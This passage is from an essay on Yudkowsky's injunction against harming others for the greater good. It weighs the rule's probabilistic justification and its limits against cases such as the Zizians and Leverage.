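Yudkowsky's reason was that human brains are unreliable judges of when the greater good justifies doing harm. Evolution favoured people who seized power and used it for themselves, and those who sincerely believed they were acting for the tribe's good were better at seizing it. So when people conclude that they must lie, steal or kill for everyone's benefit, the conclusion may well come from that inheritance. They can't detect this by checking their sincerity, because they really are sincere. Yudkowsky claimed only that humans should behave as if good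 ends never justify such means, not that this is true for every possible mind.

The formula for judging persuasive arguments shows how strong this case is. Suppose that one person in a million is ever in a situation where an unprovoked killing would do more good than harm, and that one in a thousand becomes convinced of it wrongly. Then the chance that a convinced person is right is about

*0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%*

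Suppose a person's conviction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and acting on it would save 100 lives if it is right and lose one if it is wrong. On average, acting would save 0.1 lives and lose almost one, so the person should stay at home, however good the argument looks.

The answer changes if he believes that the killing would save all eight billion people alive. A 0.1% chance of that is worth eight million lives in expectation, so by this calculation he should go ahead. Yudkowsky needed a rule because high enough stakes outweigh any discount, and people who think the world is about to end always believe that the stakes are that high. Somebody who keeps the rule rejects the calculation once it would justify murder, just as Yudkowsky rejected it when it would have justified paying the mugger.

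Such a strict rule would have stopped the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944, and they were probably right. The rule is still worth having if wrongly convinced people outnumber rightly convinced ones by a thousand to one, or even by ten to one.

The injunction is good advice for an individual. People can follow it without finding the flaw in an argument, so it would have protected someone who could not see what was wrong with LaSota's decision theory. It is also much narrower than epistemic learned helplessness, because it rules out only a few acts. A person can still believe that AI is dangerous, or that eating meat is an atrocity, and change jobs or diets accordingly.

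If the allegations are true, the Zizians did not follow Yudkowsky's injunction, so it protected no one from them. His posts had been online for years, and LaSota had read a great deal of his work. A person who is proud of following every argument to its end can treat the rule as one more argument and find an exception to it. Yudkowsky could ask people to adopt injunctions, but he could not make people follow them through a blog post. Most people refrain from murder without needing a theory of corrupted brains, because of their upbringing and because their friends would be appalled.

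Exceptions for self-defence cause more trouble. Nearly everyone accepts one, but a rule against starting violence does not restrain a person who sees a rent demand or a traffic stop as an attack. In court filings, Michelle Zajko called the border agents murderers and said Youngblut had been framed, according to The Independent. Someone who is sure that the other side has already started the violence would need a stricter rule, such as leaving whenever she safely can, or asking someone outside the group before she picks up a weapon.

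Injunctions also work badly against harm that builds up gradually. Leverage had no single act comparable to a killing that a rule could have forbidden. No single hour of questioning a colleague about her motives is plainly wrong. Ordinary working arrangements would have helped more, such as a manager who is not also the staff's therapist, a home that does not depend on the job, and friends outside the project.
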